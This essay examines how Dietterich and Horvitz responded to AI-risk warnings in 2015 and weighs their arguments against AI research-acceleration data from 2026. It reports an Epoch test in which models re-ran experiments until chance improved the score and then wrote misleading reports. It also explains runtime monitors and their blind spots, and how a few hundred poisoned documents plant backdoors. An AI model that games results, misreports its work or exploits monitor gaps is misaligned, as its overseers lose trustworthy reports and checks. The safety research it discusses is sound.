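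Other signatories also tried to calm the debate. On 16 January Toby Walsh, an AI professor in Sydney, wrote in *Artificial Intelligence should benefit society, not create threats* (Walsh, 2015) that he had signed early and that AI able to threaten society was probably 30 or 40 years away. He added, with some humour, that researchers had been giving that same estimate for 30 or 40 years. He thought climate change was more urgent, and so were two other AI problems, autonomous weapons and the loss of jobs.

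The coverage also exposed researchers to criticism from the other side. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) added a paragraph to a later version of the priorities document, which kept the same title, saying that people had called their agenda "anti-AI" and that they "vigorously contest this characterization".

### The joint post and the BBC story

Dietterich and Horvitz published their joint post on 26 January, during AAAI's winter conference in Austin, Texas. They began with the "luminaries" who had spoken about AI as a threat to humanity, then spent most of the opening on what AI already did for people. Besides the phones and maps, they mentioned that AI methods had recently found subtle interactions between medicines that put patients at risk of serious side effects. They then turned to "dystopian futures" with superintelligent machines and remarked that new technologies naturally "generate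 new anxieties". With that remark they treated the warnings as a psychological reaction before addressing them as an argument, which may be one reason readers were soon disputing whether the post played down the danger.

AAAI's January 2015 conference already included the kind of research on long-term risk that some readers said AAAI's president was brushing aside. Walsh had helped bring a workshop on AI and ethics to Austin, the first of its kind, where Hibbard had a paper on machines that corrupt their own reward signal. That same week, researchers from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to control superintelligent systems, presented their paper on corrigibility at an AAAI workshop.

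Horvitz's most quoted remark came two days after the post. He raised the concern that people might lose control of some kinds of intelligence and said, "I fundamentally don't think that's going to happen." The BBC took the key comments from a video marking his receipt of AAAI's Feigenbaum Prize, though its page also includes an interview clip. When Prowse (2015), in *#mscedc BBC News*, linked to the story on Twitter on 28 January, its headline was "AI will not kill us, says Microsoft Research chief". The headline is now *Out of control AI will not kill us, believes Microsoft Research chief* (BBC News).

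Horvitz's reason was that he expected that "we will be very proactive in terms of how we field AI systems". He was predicting that people would stay in control because they would be careful, which does not imply that a careless developer would be safe. In the same story he called AI "the next if not last enduring competitive battlefield among major IT companies" and said that more than a quarter of his laboratory's attention and resources went to it. Competing companies have reasons to skip precautions, and he did not explain why he expected them to be proactive anyway.

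The qualification disappeared as the story spread. HuffPost UK's *Microsoft Research Chief Says AI Is No Threat* contrasted Horvitz with Microsoft's co-founder, Bill Gates, who had said he was concerned about superintelligence. Horvitz objected in April, when he appeared with Russell and Tegmark on the radio programme Science Friday. He said that he and Gates were close and had recently discussed the subject at length, and that the reported disagreements were overblown (Galef, 2015, *Russell, Horvitz, and Tegmark on Science Friday*).

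In an essay about the prize on Microsoft's research blog, Horvitz was more careful than in the video. He wrote that he and Dietterich had meant their post "to complement" the press discussion of AI's dangers. He was optimistic but said people would have to "remain vigilant". Cars and surgical robots, he wrote, had to resist hackers and behave safely and "in accordance with our goals", even in unforeseen situations. He thought verification and good engineering could achieve this, though there was "much work to be done". Outside journalists were not solely to blame for the distortion, however, as the links at the foot of the essay include a news story titled "Scientists say AI fears unfounded, could hinder tech advances".

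### Dietterich's statement in March

Oregon State University published a statement by Dietterich in *Artificial intelligence systems more apt to fail than to destroy* (Stauth, 2015), dated 24 March. Musk's gift, which Dietterich welcomed, had prompted the statement. He said that a few small academic circles had long discussed the risks of AI, which were now getting "some long-overdue attention". He called the attention and the money "a very important step".

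He said that people were about to hand over driving, rescue work and even weapons to enormously complex algorithms, and that "the biggest risk is that those algorithms may not always work". A chess program, for example, can beat any human and still make a wrong move. He proposed designing the whole system so that it stays safe "even when the AI components commit errors". He expected cyberattacks to be the first of the malicious threats to arrive, and suggested them as a good place to start spending the new money.

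Dietterich thought the idea of machines becoming self-aware and trying to exterminate people was closer to science fiction than to fact. He was surely right, but that story comes from films and headlines. Neither the letter nor the priorities document mentions self-awareness, and the argument about the off switch assumes only that a system pursues its task competently. That argument also holds despite his point about reliability, because a system can work exactly as its designers specified and still resist correction.

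The press seems to have influenced the two men mainly by giving them a cruder argument to answer than Bostrom's. Much of what they told the public in these months responded to talk of killer robots and didn't address his better argument. Their priorities had hardly changed since 2009, well before the headlines, and GiveWell, a charity evaluator, had talked to Dietterich about AI safety research as early as April 2014 (*A conversation with Tom Dietterich on April 28th, 2014*).

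### Whether signing and reassuring were consistent

One can argue that Horvitz and Dietterich contradicted themselves. Both had commented on the priorities document, so they knew that half of it was about systems far more capable than any in existence, and as signatories they lent that research their standing. Within weeks, Horvitz was telling a much larger audience that people would not lose control, and by March Dietterich was talking about science fiction. The insurance argument works only if the probability is more than negligible, but a reader of the BBC's headline would have concluded that it was close to zero. Horvitz's reassurance could even undermine itself, because if people stay in control by taking precautions, persuading them that there is nothing to fear makes those precautions less likely.

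Horvitz could expect people to keep control of AI and still want research that would help them do so, just as most people who insure a house don't expect it to burn down. The letter did not commit its signatories to any estimate of how likely the threat was, and Walsh had signed it while saying publicly that the threat was decades away.

Dietterich's best defence is an essay he wrote that year for the website Edge, *How To Create an Intelligence Explosion and How to Prevent One* (Dietterich, 2015). He argued that an explosion could not happen by accident, because a system would have to repeat four steps. First, it would run experiments on the world, since pure reasoning rarely produces new knowledge. It would then discover structure in the results that allowed shortcuts through problems that otherwise take exponentially more computation as they grow. Next, it would design new hardware and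 algorithms around those shortcuts. Last, it would give these "offspring" the autonomy and resources to start the cycle again.

He knew of no system that had done the last of these, which he saw as the only source of the danger. He expected nearly all the offspring to fail, but with enough attempts "we cannot rule out the possibility of an intelligence explosion". He considered regulating research on automated design but thought the rules would be hard to enforce. He preferred to limit the resources that such a system could pass on. He wrote that engineers do this every day when they test new devices, and that "in practice it is easy".

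That last claim is the weakest in the essay. Dietterich dismissed the "devious" system that talks people into giving it more resources as great science fiction, but the priorities document lists acquiring resources as another natural subgoal for a capable machine. The machine may not need to be devious either, if a company finds that the machine earns more with more computers. Still, Dietterich had worked out where to stop the danger, so he probably did not think it was imaginary.

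On balance, both men's beliefs were consistent with signing the open letter, more clearly in Dietterich's case than in Horvitz's. What they emphasized in public is harder to defend. Dietterich, AAAI's president, told readers of Edge that people "must not grant autonomy to systems that we do not understand". In the Oregon State press release, which was aimed at newspapers, he warned about wrong moves and cyberattacks but did not mention that rule.

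## The October 2015 essay: what it granted, what it put first and why

*Rise of Concerns About AI*, which Dietterich and Horvitz published that October, warned that an autonomous system running "without careful human oversight and failsafe mechanisms could be especially dangerous". This is milder than Dietterich's rule against giving autonomy to systems that people do not understand. The essay takes up three pages of the magazine's Viewpoint section. Only two of its ten references, Bostrom's book and Good's 1965 paper, are about superintelligence. Most of the others concern software that monitors other software, or people and machines working together.

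### What Dietterich and Horvitz granted

After describing the benefits of AI, Dietterich and Horvitz conceded more to the warnings than Horvitz had in his remarks to the BBC. Computer scientists, they wrote, "must continue to investigate and address concerns" about losing control of machine intelligence "via any pathway". They had just argued that an intelligence explosion was unlikely, but they thought that even without one, "processes of self-design and optimization might still lead to significant jumps in competencies". A program that improved itself greatly once and then stalled could still surpass its makers.

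They also described a danger that does not depend on such a jump. An autonomous system "would not need to be particularly intelligent to pose risks", they wrote, if somebody gave it access to machines that synthesise biologically active molecules, large parts of the financial markets, major weapons or "generalized task markets". The idea of task markets came from a 2010 paper by Dafna Shahaf and Horvitz, in which people and machines both take on pieces of a larger job. A program with money to spend in such a market could hire people to do physical work it could not do itself.

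That concession fits badly with Dietterich and Horvitz's best-known estimate, "very small and far in the future," which they applied to every pathway. If a system needs only access to be dangerous, the danger could arrive without any scientific advance, as soon as someone connected an existing program to the wrong equipment. The estimate suits the superintelligent scenario much better than this simple one. Horvitz had told the BBC that people would be careful about how they used AI, so perhaps the two assumed that nobody would make such a connection without safeguards, but they did not say so in the essay.

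The estimate is also oddly placed. The two men wrote that computer scientists should study loss of control even where they "judge the risks to be very small and far in the future". Read strictly, this doesn't commit the two men to the estimate. It's still fair to attribute it to them, since they had been saying similar things all year, but they attached no probability or date to it.

They wrote that if study showed a significant risk, researchers would have to "develop and adopt safety practices" to remove or reduce it, and they wanted the study to cover even temporary losses of control. But this wording puts safeguards after the finding. In the priorities document that accompanied January's open letter, Russell and his co-authors had argued for working on safeguards while the probability was still unknown. If clear evidence came late, researchers following the October wording might have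 no time left to build safeguards.

### What they put first

The next sentence gave the essay its direction. "More importantly," Dietterich and Horvitz wrote, "we urge the computer science research community to focus intensively" on nearer challenges. They named five classes of risk:

- programming errors in AI software
- cyberattacks on AI systems
- the "Sorcerer's Apprentice", their name for a system that carries out an instruction literally and so defeats what the person meant
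- shared autonomy, where control of a task passes back and forth between a person and a machine
- the effects of automation on jobs and the distribution of wealth

Their stated reason was that society was coming to rely on such systems for "high-stakes decisions". In a video that Communications of the ACM released with the essay, Dietterich said a phone assistant does little harm if it gets a film's start time wrong, but a self-driving car can crash and a surgical robot can kill the patient. He considered the short-term fears "definitely justified". The fear of machines getting too smart seems to have surprised him more, because for years people had told AI researchers that "computers are so stupid" and that their work would never succeed.

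The difference in priority is clearest in what the two men asked for and from whom. They urged colleagues, industry and government funding agencies to devote more attention to software quality, cybersecurity and collaboration between people and computers. For the long-term concerns, they wrote that "scholarly work is needed", through research, meetings and efforts such as the AAAI panel and AI100, but they did not address any funders.

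Microsoft promoted the essay in much the same spirit. Linn's post on the company's research blog, *Artificial intelligence is raising concerns, and here's what researchers are doing*, quotes the sentence about loss of control in full, but its main recommendation is to focus "even more intensely" on near-term challenges. Linn added a risk of her own, "Fear", and placed under it the essay's advice that computer scientists talk openly with the public.

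### Jobs and wages

The fifth risk is that AI could put people out of work. Unlike the others, it can occur even when a program has no bugs, is safe from hackers and follows instructions perfectly. Dietterich and Horvitz wrote that "several lines of evidence" suggested that AI-based automation was at least partly responsible for a growing gap between economic output per person and the median wage.

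Output per person can rise without the median wage rising, because output per person is an average, while the median wage is what the worker in the middle earns. Suppose five workers produce and earn $20,000, $30,000, $40,000, $50,000 and $60,000. The average and the median are both $40,000. If new software raises the best-paid worker's output and pay to $160,000, the average rises to $60,000 but the median stays at $40,000.

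Foreign competition, weaker unions and a larger share of income going to profits can also widen the gap, so the gap alone doesn't show what caused it. The only reference Dietterich and Horvitz gave here was *The Second Machine Age* (2014), a book by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee about digital technology in general. The phrase "at least partially responsible" is cautious, but it could mean anything from a trace to nearly all of the gap. The claim is compatible with Dietterich and Horvitz's view that AI had made little progress towards general intelligence, since a program doesn't need it to replace a narrow job.

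In the video, Dietterich worried less about the number of jobs than about whether a very small fraction of the population might control the AI systems and reap "all the financial benefit". By including the issue, the AAAI leaders had moved somewhat closer to Hibbard, an earlier critic who had made nearly the same complaint about the 2008–2009 panel.

They were less sure what computer scientists could do about economic disruption. These questions, they wrote, "move beyond computer science" into economic policy. In calling for more work, they named the four technical risks as those current research was addressing, and moved economic disruption to the paragraph on longer-term concerns, next to superintelligence. So jobs and wages appear in the essay as a near-term risk and, a page later, as a long-term one. They probably belong under both headings, but the double placement suggests that the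 division between near and long term partly reflected what computer scientists knew how to study.

### Testing the order of priority

Dietterich and Horvitz ranked the risks by how likely they were to cause harm and how soon. They did not weigh how large each harm would be or how long a defence would take to develop. Including those factors can reverse the ranking.

| | Faults in cars and hospital software | Loss of control of a far more capable system |
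|---|---|---|
| Chance of the harm | 90% | 1% |
| Size of the harm | $50 billion | $100 trillion |
| Expected loss (chance × size) | $45 billion | $1 trillion |
| Share of the loss that research begun now prevents | 20% | 2% |
| Value of that research | $9 billion | $20 billion |

The faults are ninety times as likely as the distant danger, so they come first if problems are ranked by likelihood. But the expected loss from the distant danger is about twenty-two times as large. Research on the distant danger is much less effective in this example, but it still prevents more expected loss than research on the faults.

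The fourth row shows the effect of lead time. Suppose that good safeguards take fifteen years to work out and that nobody knows when the machines will arrive. If researchers wait ten years before starting, the machines are more likely to arrive before the safeguards are ready. If this halves the share they can prevent, from 2 to 1 per cent, the delay costs $10 billion, which is more than the total value of the near-term research. Waiting for firm evidence is therefore expensive if the evidence appears at about the same time as the machines.

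Economists usually discount future losses, giving them less weight the further off they are. At 5 per cent a year over thirty years, the $20 billion shrinks to $4.6 billion, which puts the near-term research ahead again. Discounting is the most direct way to favour nearer losses, but many philosophers object to treating a death in thirty years as a quarter as bad as a death today.

A better defence of the essay is that the 2 per cent is too high. With these numbers, the distant research is worth more only if it can prevent at least 0.9 per cent of the loss. In 2015, researchers had no highly capable general system to experiment on and did not know how engineers would build one. The priorities document partly supports this defence. Its long-term section on verification was largely about programs that rewrite themselves and prove theorems about their successors. The strongest systems of 2026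 are instead neural networks that learn from data, and nobody can prove much about how they will behave, so someone who had spent 2015 on self-referential proofs would have little to apply today.

But this isn't true of everything on the long-term list. Researchers can ask how to make a system accept being switched off, or learn what people value from how they behave, without knowing what the system is made of. Early work can also train people and establish a subject, even if its first theorems turn out to be useless, and I. J. Good's successors would have needed only a small budget to do that.

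Dietterich and Horvitz wrote in the essay that current research was addressing all four technical risks and that American agencies and companies were supporting "a wide range of cybersecurity research projects". Hardly anyone was paying for work on loss of control, and extra money usually achieves more in a field with almost no funding than in a well-funded one. If the near-term problems were growing faster than the effort to solve them, as the two men feared, that would justify spending more on them, but it would not by itself justify putting them ahead of loss of control with the words "more importantly".

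On balance, their ranking was reasonable advice for a typical computer scientist in 2015, who knew how to fix bugs but not how to align a superintelligence. It was weaker advice for the field as a whole, which could have assigned a few hundred people to work on an unlikely catastrophe without neglecting anything else.

### The argument from computational complexity

Much of Dietterich and Horvitz's case for calling the danger distant rests on a one-sentence technical claim that an intelligence explosion "runs counter to our current understandings" of the limits that computational complexity places on algorithms for learning and reasoning. They did not elaborate, and they admitted that nobody had explored the possibility formally. The claim is the essay's only argument about the explosion itself rather than the state of AI in 2015.

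Complexity theory studies how the work a problem requires grows with its size. In the video, Dietterich described an example from his own research, choosing which parts of a forest to clear of built-up vegetation so that fires do less damage. Clearing is expensive, so managers can clear only some areas. With *n* patches, each cleared or left alone, there are 2ⁿ possible plans. Forty patches give about a trillion plans, and each additional patch doubles the number.

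A planner who checks every plan gains little from a faster computer. Ten more patches multiply the number of plans by 2¹⁰, or about a thousand, so a computer a thousand times as fast raises the limit only from forty patches to fifty. Another thousandfold increase in speed raises it to sixty. If the work grew as *n*³ instead, each thousandfold increase would multiply the limit by ten, to four hundred patches and then four thousand.

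The argument against an explosion is that designing a better AI involves learning and reasoning, and many such problems appear to be exponential. A machine that improved its own hardware or software a thousandfold would therefore get only a small, fixed step further with the next design problem. The step after that would need another thousandfold improvement, so the machine's ability would grow slowly instead of exploding.

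This is a serious argument, and it refutes one popular idea, that a machine that thinks a million times faster would be a million times better at everything. But it has two main weaknesses.

Results about exponential difficulty usually concern solving the hardest cases exactly, but useful work often requires neither an exact answer nor a solution to the hardest cases. For example, nobody knows a method that is fast in every case for finding a delivery company's shortest route through hundreds of towns. Yet in 1976 Nicos Christofides described a fast method that always finds a route at most 50% longer than the shortest, provided that detours never save distance. For some other problems, even a rough answer is provably about as hard to get as an exact one. But Dietterich and Horvitz supplied a counterexample to their own reasoning when they credited researchers with "much progress" in verifying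 software. No algorithm can decide for every possible program whether it meets its specification, but engineers still verify real programs because these are not the worst case.

The limits also apply to people. A brain cannot check 2⁴⁰ plans either, so human foresters rely on approximation and habit, and a machine that chose better patches would outperform them without coming near the best plan. In chess, the work needed for perfect play grows exponentially with the size of the board, but a program can still beat every human player, as Dietterich had pointed out in March, while sometimes making a wrong move. Bostrom defined a superintelligence by comparison with people, and complexity theory gives no reason to think that the limit it implies is anywhere near human ability.

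Dietterich had partly answered the argument himself. His essay for Edge that year described four steps towards an intelligence explosion, the second of which was to discover structure in the world that allows shortcuts through exponentially hard problems. Whether AI design has enough such structure is an empirical question that worst-case theorems cannot settle.

### When improvement runs away

In the video, Dietterich gave a different reason for doubt. He said people were misapplying the metaphor of a nuclear chain reaction, as if bringing enough "smartonium" together would set one off. He saw "no reason to expect" such a threshold.

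He was right that nobody has identified a critical mass of intelligence. A simple growth model has a threshold all the same, though it lies in the returns to ability and not in the amount. Let *A* be a system's ability and suppose it improves at the rate

d*A*/d*t* = *cA*ᵃ,

where *c* sets the initial speed and the power *a* measures how strongly ability feeds back into further improvement. The table starts with an ability of 1 that is growing by 10 per cent a year.

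| *a* | First doubling takes | Second doubling takes | Ability after 10 years | Ability after 19 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.3 years | 11.7 years | 2.3 | 3.8 |
| 1 | 6.9 years | 6.9 years | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| 1.5 | 5.9 years | 4.1 years | 4 | 400 |

Below 1, ability keeps growing, but each doubling takes longer than the one before. At exactly 1, growth is exponential, with a constant doubling time. Above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and in the last row ability becomes infinite after twenty years. Nothing real becomes infinite, so the model must fail before then, when chips, electricity or experiments run short. The model doesn't predict how high ability would have climbed by that point.

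The power *a* depends on two opposing effects. Suppose a system of ability *A* does *A*ᵏ units of research a year, and the next improvement requires *A*ʰ units. Then the rate of improvement is *A*ᵏ divided by *A*ʰ, and *a* = *k* − *h*. If more capable machines do much more research (*k* is large) and new ideas do not become much harder to find (*h* is small), the result is runaway improvement. The complexity argument is that the research required for the next improvement rises exponentially, faster than any power of *A*, so growth becomes very slow however good the machines become at research.

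The model also depends on how one measures ability. Exponential growth on one scale is a straight line on another, so a claim that AI is "accelerating" means little until someone specifies the scale. In 2015 researchers had no agreed scale, and nobody could have estimated *a* from data.

### AI research by AI in late 2026

Eleven years later there are measurements of what AI systems can do, though they do not all agree. The best-known scale comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a system's time horizon as the time a human expert would need for tasks that the system completes half the time. To estimate it, METR fits a curve to each system's successes and failures and finds where it crosses 50 per cent. By May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November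 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, extended the chart with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that some abilities were still improving exponentially and put the doubling time on the original chart at four months.

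The trend has survived some criticism. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated it while allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time always changed by less than 10 per cent, although the horizons themselves could be too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) did not dispute the exponential growth either, but found that the scale is uneven. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

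A constant doubling time is consistent with *a* = 1 but doesn't establish it, because companies have also been spending more and more on chips and researchers, which could produce exponential growth without feedback. Steady progress from exponentially growing amounts of computing is even roughly what the complexity argument would predict. Detecting feedback requires finding out whether, and how much, AI systems are contributing to AI research.

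In October they were still weak at the hardest part of that research, inventing something new. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, described a test by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch gave two leading models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, 3,000 hours each on the specialised chips that train AI, cut them off from the internet, and asked each for a new training technique. It compared the results with a method that people had recently published and the models had not seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain after an adjustment for slower training, apparently by reusing older ideas. Fable 5 made no real gain. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, then wrote misleading reports of the results. Two newer models that had probably seen the human paper during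 training also fell short of the human method.

In terms of Dietterich's four steps, the models could run the experiments but could not find new structure in the results. Owen and Bye concluded that AI was far from automating AI research, though they called recent progress "exceptionally fast". *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reached a similar conclusion from two case studies. METR's November work also suggests this. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful.

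But AI can speed up research without automating it if people supply the ideas and machines do most of the other work. The most direct evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, a leading AI company, interviewing employees and examining internal data. They estimated that its models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. When it included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4 times. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most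 of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

If the doubling is real, it implies a much larger increase in researchers' productivity, which the AI forecaster Cotra (2026) put at about tenfold in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes partly from more computing and partly from better software, so if computing grows no faster than before, software must improve two to three times as fast to double the total. Software research needs both labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress is proportional to the square root of labour, and a two- to threefold speed-up takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra's estimate is higher because it also allows for ideas becoming harder to find. Employees' informal reports of a twelvefold boost are surprisingly close to it, though people are poor judges of their own productivity.

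These figures illustrate diminishing returns, since a tenfold increase in labour only doubles the pace, but they do not seem to show the barrier that exponential difficulty would create. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR as finding no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. That is evidence that complexity has not held back progress so far, but much weaker evidence about what happens after several more doublings.

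Internal data from other companies are a reason to discount the benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared task lengths extrapolated from METR's chart with those OpenAI and Google had measured in their own work. At 80 per cent reliability, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Real work is messier than a test with a checkable answer, so a horizon of many hours on METR's tasks may correspond to well under an hour in an office.

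None of this gives a value for *a*. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), the researcher Tom Davidson came closest to asking the right question. He split the feedback loop into stages: better AI provides more research labour, more labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. An explosion requires the whole loop to be strong enough to speed itself up with a fixed amount of computing power. METR's findings persuaded him that the first stage was much stronger than he had thought. The second might still fail, because researchers with unlimited labour would have to wait for computers to run their experiments. He concluded that it "still could go either way". Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, argued that the data behind the debate are shakier than most people realise and that experiments would help most.

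Dietterich and Horvitz were therefore too quick to suggest that complexity theory counted heavily against an explosion, though nobody has shown that one will happen. Their concession that self-design could bring "significant jumps" looks stronger in 2026 than the argument it qualified. Such jumps also matter more for loss of control than the shape of the growth curve. Chan, Padarath and colleagues pointed out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) that automated researchers can produce more code and experiments than people have time to review, and that people who stop doing the work themselves may lose the knowledge they need to spot errors. Both problems could arise with *a* well below 1.

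## Software errors and cyberattacks: the first two risks the essay named

*Rise of Concerns About AI*, published by Dietterich and Horvitz in October 2015, named programming errors in AI software as the first of its five risks. Ordinary bugs had already contributed to deaths and very costly failures, but engineers had also learned to build some software, such as autopilots, to a very high standard. Dietterich and Horvitz wanted "similar practices" for AI, and they asked for both guarantees in advance and automatic checks while a system runs. They admitted that it would be hard to guarantee the behaviour of a system built by machine learning, and hard to make one behave well in situations nobody had foreseen.

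### Why an autopilot is easier to check

Engineers write the part of an autopilot that holds an aircraft at a chosen altitude from a specification. A simplified one might require the aircraft to stay within 50 feet of that altitude and never pitch by more than 10 degrees. The program reads a few numbers, such as speed and altitude, each with a known range. Engineers can trace every line of code to a requirement, test the extreme values, and sometimes prove that the program meets the specification for every value in those ranges.

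A learned system that finds pedestrians in camera pictures has no such specification, because nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. Engineers instead collect labelled pictures, and a training program adjusts millions of numbers inside the system until its answers match the labels. The finished system may contain no programming error and still mistake a person in a wheelchair for a shopping trolley, so "programming errors" is a slightly misleading name for this risk.

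Proof does work in some small cases. In 2017 Guy Katz, then at Stanford University, and his colleagues proved several properties of experimental neural networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. One was that a network would not indicate a clear sky when another aircraft was close, directly ahead and approaching. Each network had only 300 artificial neurons. Its five inputs were physical quantities such as distance and speed, so the researchers could define "directly ahead", which they could not have done for a camera picture.

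Testing has a different limit. If a system errs with probability *p*, it passes *n* tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5 per cent gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, so after 30,000 tests without an error, engineers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the system errs less than once in 10,000 decisions. But this holds only if the tests are a fair sample of the situations in which the system will be used.

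Suppose a pedestrian detector errs on 0.1 per cent of familiar scenes and 40 per cent of unfamiliar ones, such as snowy streets when all the training pictures came from California. Tests on more Californian pictures will keep giving an error rate of 0.1 per cent. If 5 per cent of the scenes on a real road are unfamiliar, the true rate is

0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 40% ≈ 2.1%,

about twenty-one times as high. An autopilot's designers can at least list the conditions it must handle. For a camera in a city the list has no end, and Dietterich later worked on methods that let a system recognise when an input is unlike anything it has learned from.

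### A monitor that watches the system

The two men's remedy was a second program that would continuously monitor the first, compare its actions with "the core intentions of the designer", and step in or raise an alarm if the actions departed from those intentions. They took the idea from runtime verification, the practice of checking a program while it runs. One paper they cited, by Chen and Rosu in 2003, combined a program's specification with its code so that the computer could check the program against the specification during use. Another, from 2014, applied runtime verification to robots.

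Such a monitor can be much simpler than the system it checks. A self-driving car chooses among thousands of possible paths, but its monitor may only need to confirm that the car can stop in time. A car travelling at speed *v* and braking at rate *b* stops in a distance of *v*²/(2*b*). At 20 metres per second (72 kilometres an hour), with braking of 8 metres per second squared, that is 25 metres. If the clear road ahead shrinks to that distance plus a margin, the monitor applies the brakes. Engineers can write this rule down, then test it and prove properties of it as they would for an autopilot.

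The monitor still needs a measurement of how much clear road is ahead. If that measurement comes from the same learned vision system that has just failed to detect a white lorry, the monitor won't detect a problem. A separate sensor such as radar helps, provided it doesn't fail in the same conditions.

Even a good monitor can often intervene when nothing is wrong. A system that makes 10 decisions a second, or 36,000 an hour, and gets 99.9 per cent of them right makes about 36 errors an hour. A monitor that catches 95 per cent of those errors misses about 2. If it also intervenes in 0.1 per cent of the correct decisions, it adds about 36 false alarms, so roughly half of its interventions are mistakes.

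| | Errors left per hour | False alarms per hour |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 36 | 0 |
| Monitor catches 95% of all errors | 2 | 36 |
| Monitor catches 95% of errors on familiar inputs, 50% on unfamiliar ones | 10 | 36 |

The last row assumes that half the errors come from unfamiliar inputs. It is probably the most realistic of the three, because a monitor that engineers have tuned on the same kind of data tends to fail on the same inputs. Errors also come in runs. With 36 errors in a row, the car does not see the lorry for 3.6 seconds, which is far worse than missing it for 36 scattered tenths of a second.

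How much the false alarms matter depends on what the monitor does when it intervenes. Easing off the accelerator 36 times an hour is a nuisance, but braking hard that often would make the car unusable and endanger whoever is behind it. To get down to one false alarm an hour, engineers would have to cut the rate from 0.1 per cent to about 0.003 per cent. If they do this by making the monitor less sensitive, it will usually miss more real errors. Some systems, such as an aircraft in flight, have no harmless fallback comparable to a car pulling over.

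Nobody has a rule as clear as the stopping distance for AI systems that write programs or answer questions. Developers often use a second language model as the monitor, since it can work from a plain-English description of the designer's intentions. This removes the need for a formal specification, but the original difficulty returns because the monitor is also a learned system that can receive inputs unlike its training data.

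The essay's proposal to monitor AI systems has held up better than its comparison with autopilots. The methods used for autopilots depend on a specification, which learned systems mostly lack. A monitor only requires someone to state a few things the system must not do. It also works when no one understands the system's internals, which is roughly the case with the large neural networks of 2026.

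### Two ways to corrupt an AI system

The second risk was cyberattack. Dietterich and Horvitz wrote that AI algorithms were as vulnerable as any other software, and could also be attacked in new ways. An attacker could manipulate the data a system learns from, or the preferences and trade-offs in the "utility models" it uses to score possible outcomes.

The second route needs very little tampering. Suppose a self-driving car scores each plan by its journey time in minutes plus *w* times the probability of a crash, and picks the plan with the lowest score. A fast plan takes 20 minutes and has a crash probability of 2 in 100,000. A careful plan takes 24 minutes and halves that probability. With *w* at 1,000,000, the fast plan scores 40 and the careful one 34, so the car picks the careful plan. If an attacker cuts *w* to 100,000, the scores become 22 and 25, and the car picks the fast plan.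 The cameras, maps and planner still work correctly, so testing any of them would not reveal the change.

Few of the leading systems of 2026 have a single number like *w* that someone could edit. Their developers ask people which of two answers is better, train a model to predict those judgements, and use its predictions to train the main system. In 2023 Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr studied how an attacker could insert false judgements into this process. For a modern language model, the two routes that the essay listed separately have therefore largely merged, because both involve corrupting what the model learns from.

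### How few documents it takes

Language models learn mostly from text on the public web, which almost anyone can add to. Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of that text, such as 0.1 per cent, to corrupt a model. Larger models would then be safer because they are trained on more text. In October 2025, a team from Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, published an experiment that contradicted this assumption.

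Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch. The models had four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the larger ones were trained on proportionally more text. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document had a passage of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random fragments of words. The aim was to create a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the trigger does. A successfully poisoned model would write normally until the phrase appeared and then produce gibberish.

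They measured the effect by perplexity, roughly the number of words that seem equally plausible at each step. A rise of more than 50 after the trigger meant visibly degraded text. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 in models of every size, but the attack did not work with 100.

For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text. Under the older assumption of 0.1 per cent, an attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same length. The researchers think larger models probably learn from fewer examples, which offsets the extra clean text. If so, poisoning gets easier as models grow, because a bigger training set gives an attacker more places to hide the same few hundred documents.

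Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when the trigger made a model switch from English to German instead of producing gibberish. In another experiment, they further trained a finished model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to refuse harmful requests except when the trigger was present. They varied the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000, and the number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the training data. Without the trigger, the model refused harmful requests and did about as well on standard tests as an unpoisoned one.

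That last finding links cyberattacks to software errors. A backdoor's trigger is an extreme case of an input unlike the tests, because an attacker chooses it so that no tester will think of it. A run-time monitor could easily detect gibberish, but it would have much more trouble detecting a subtle flaw that a model inserted into a program it was writing.

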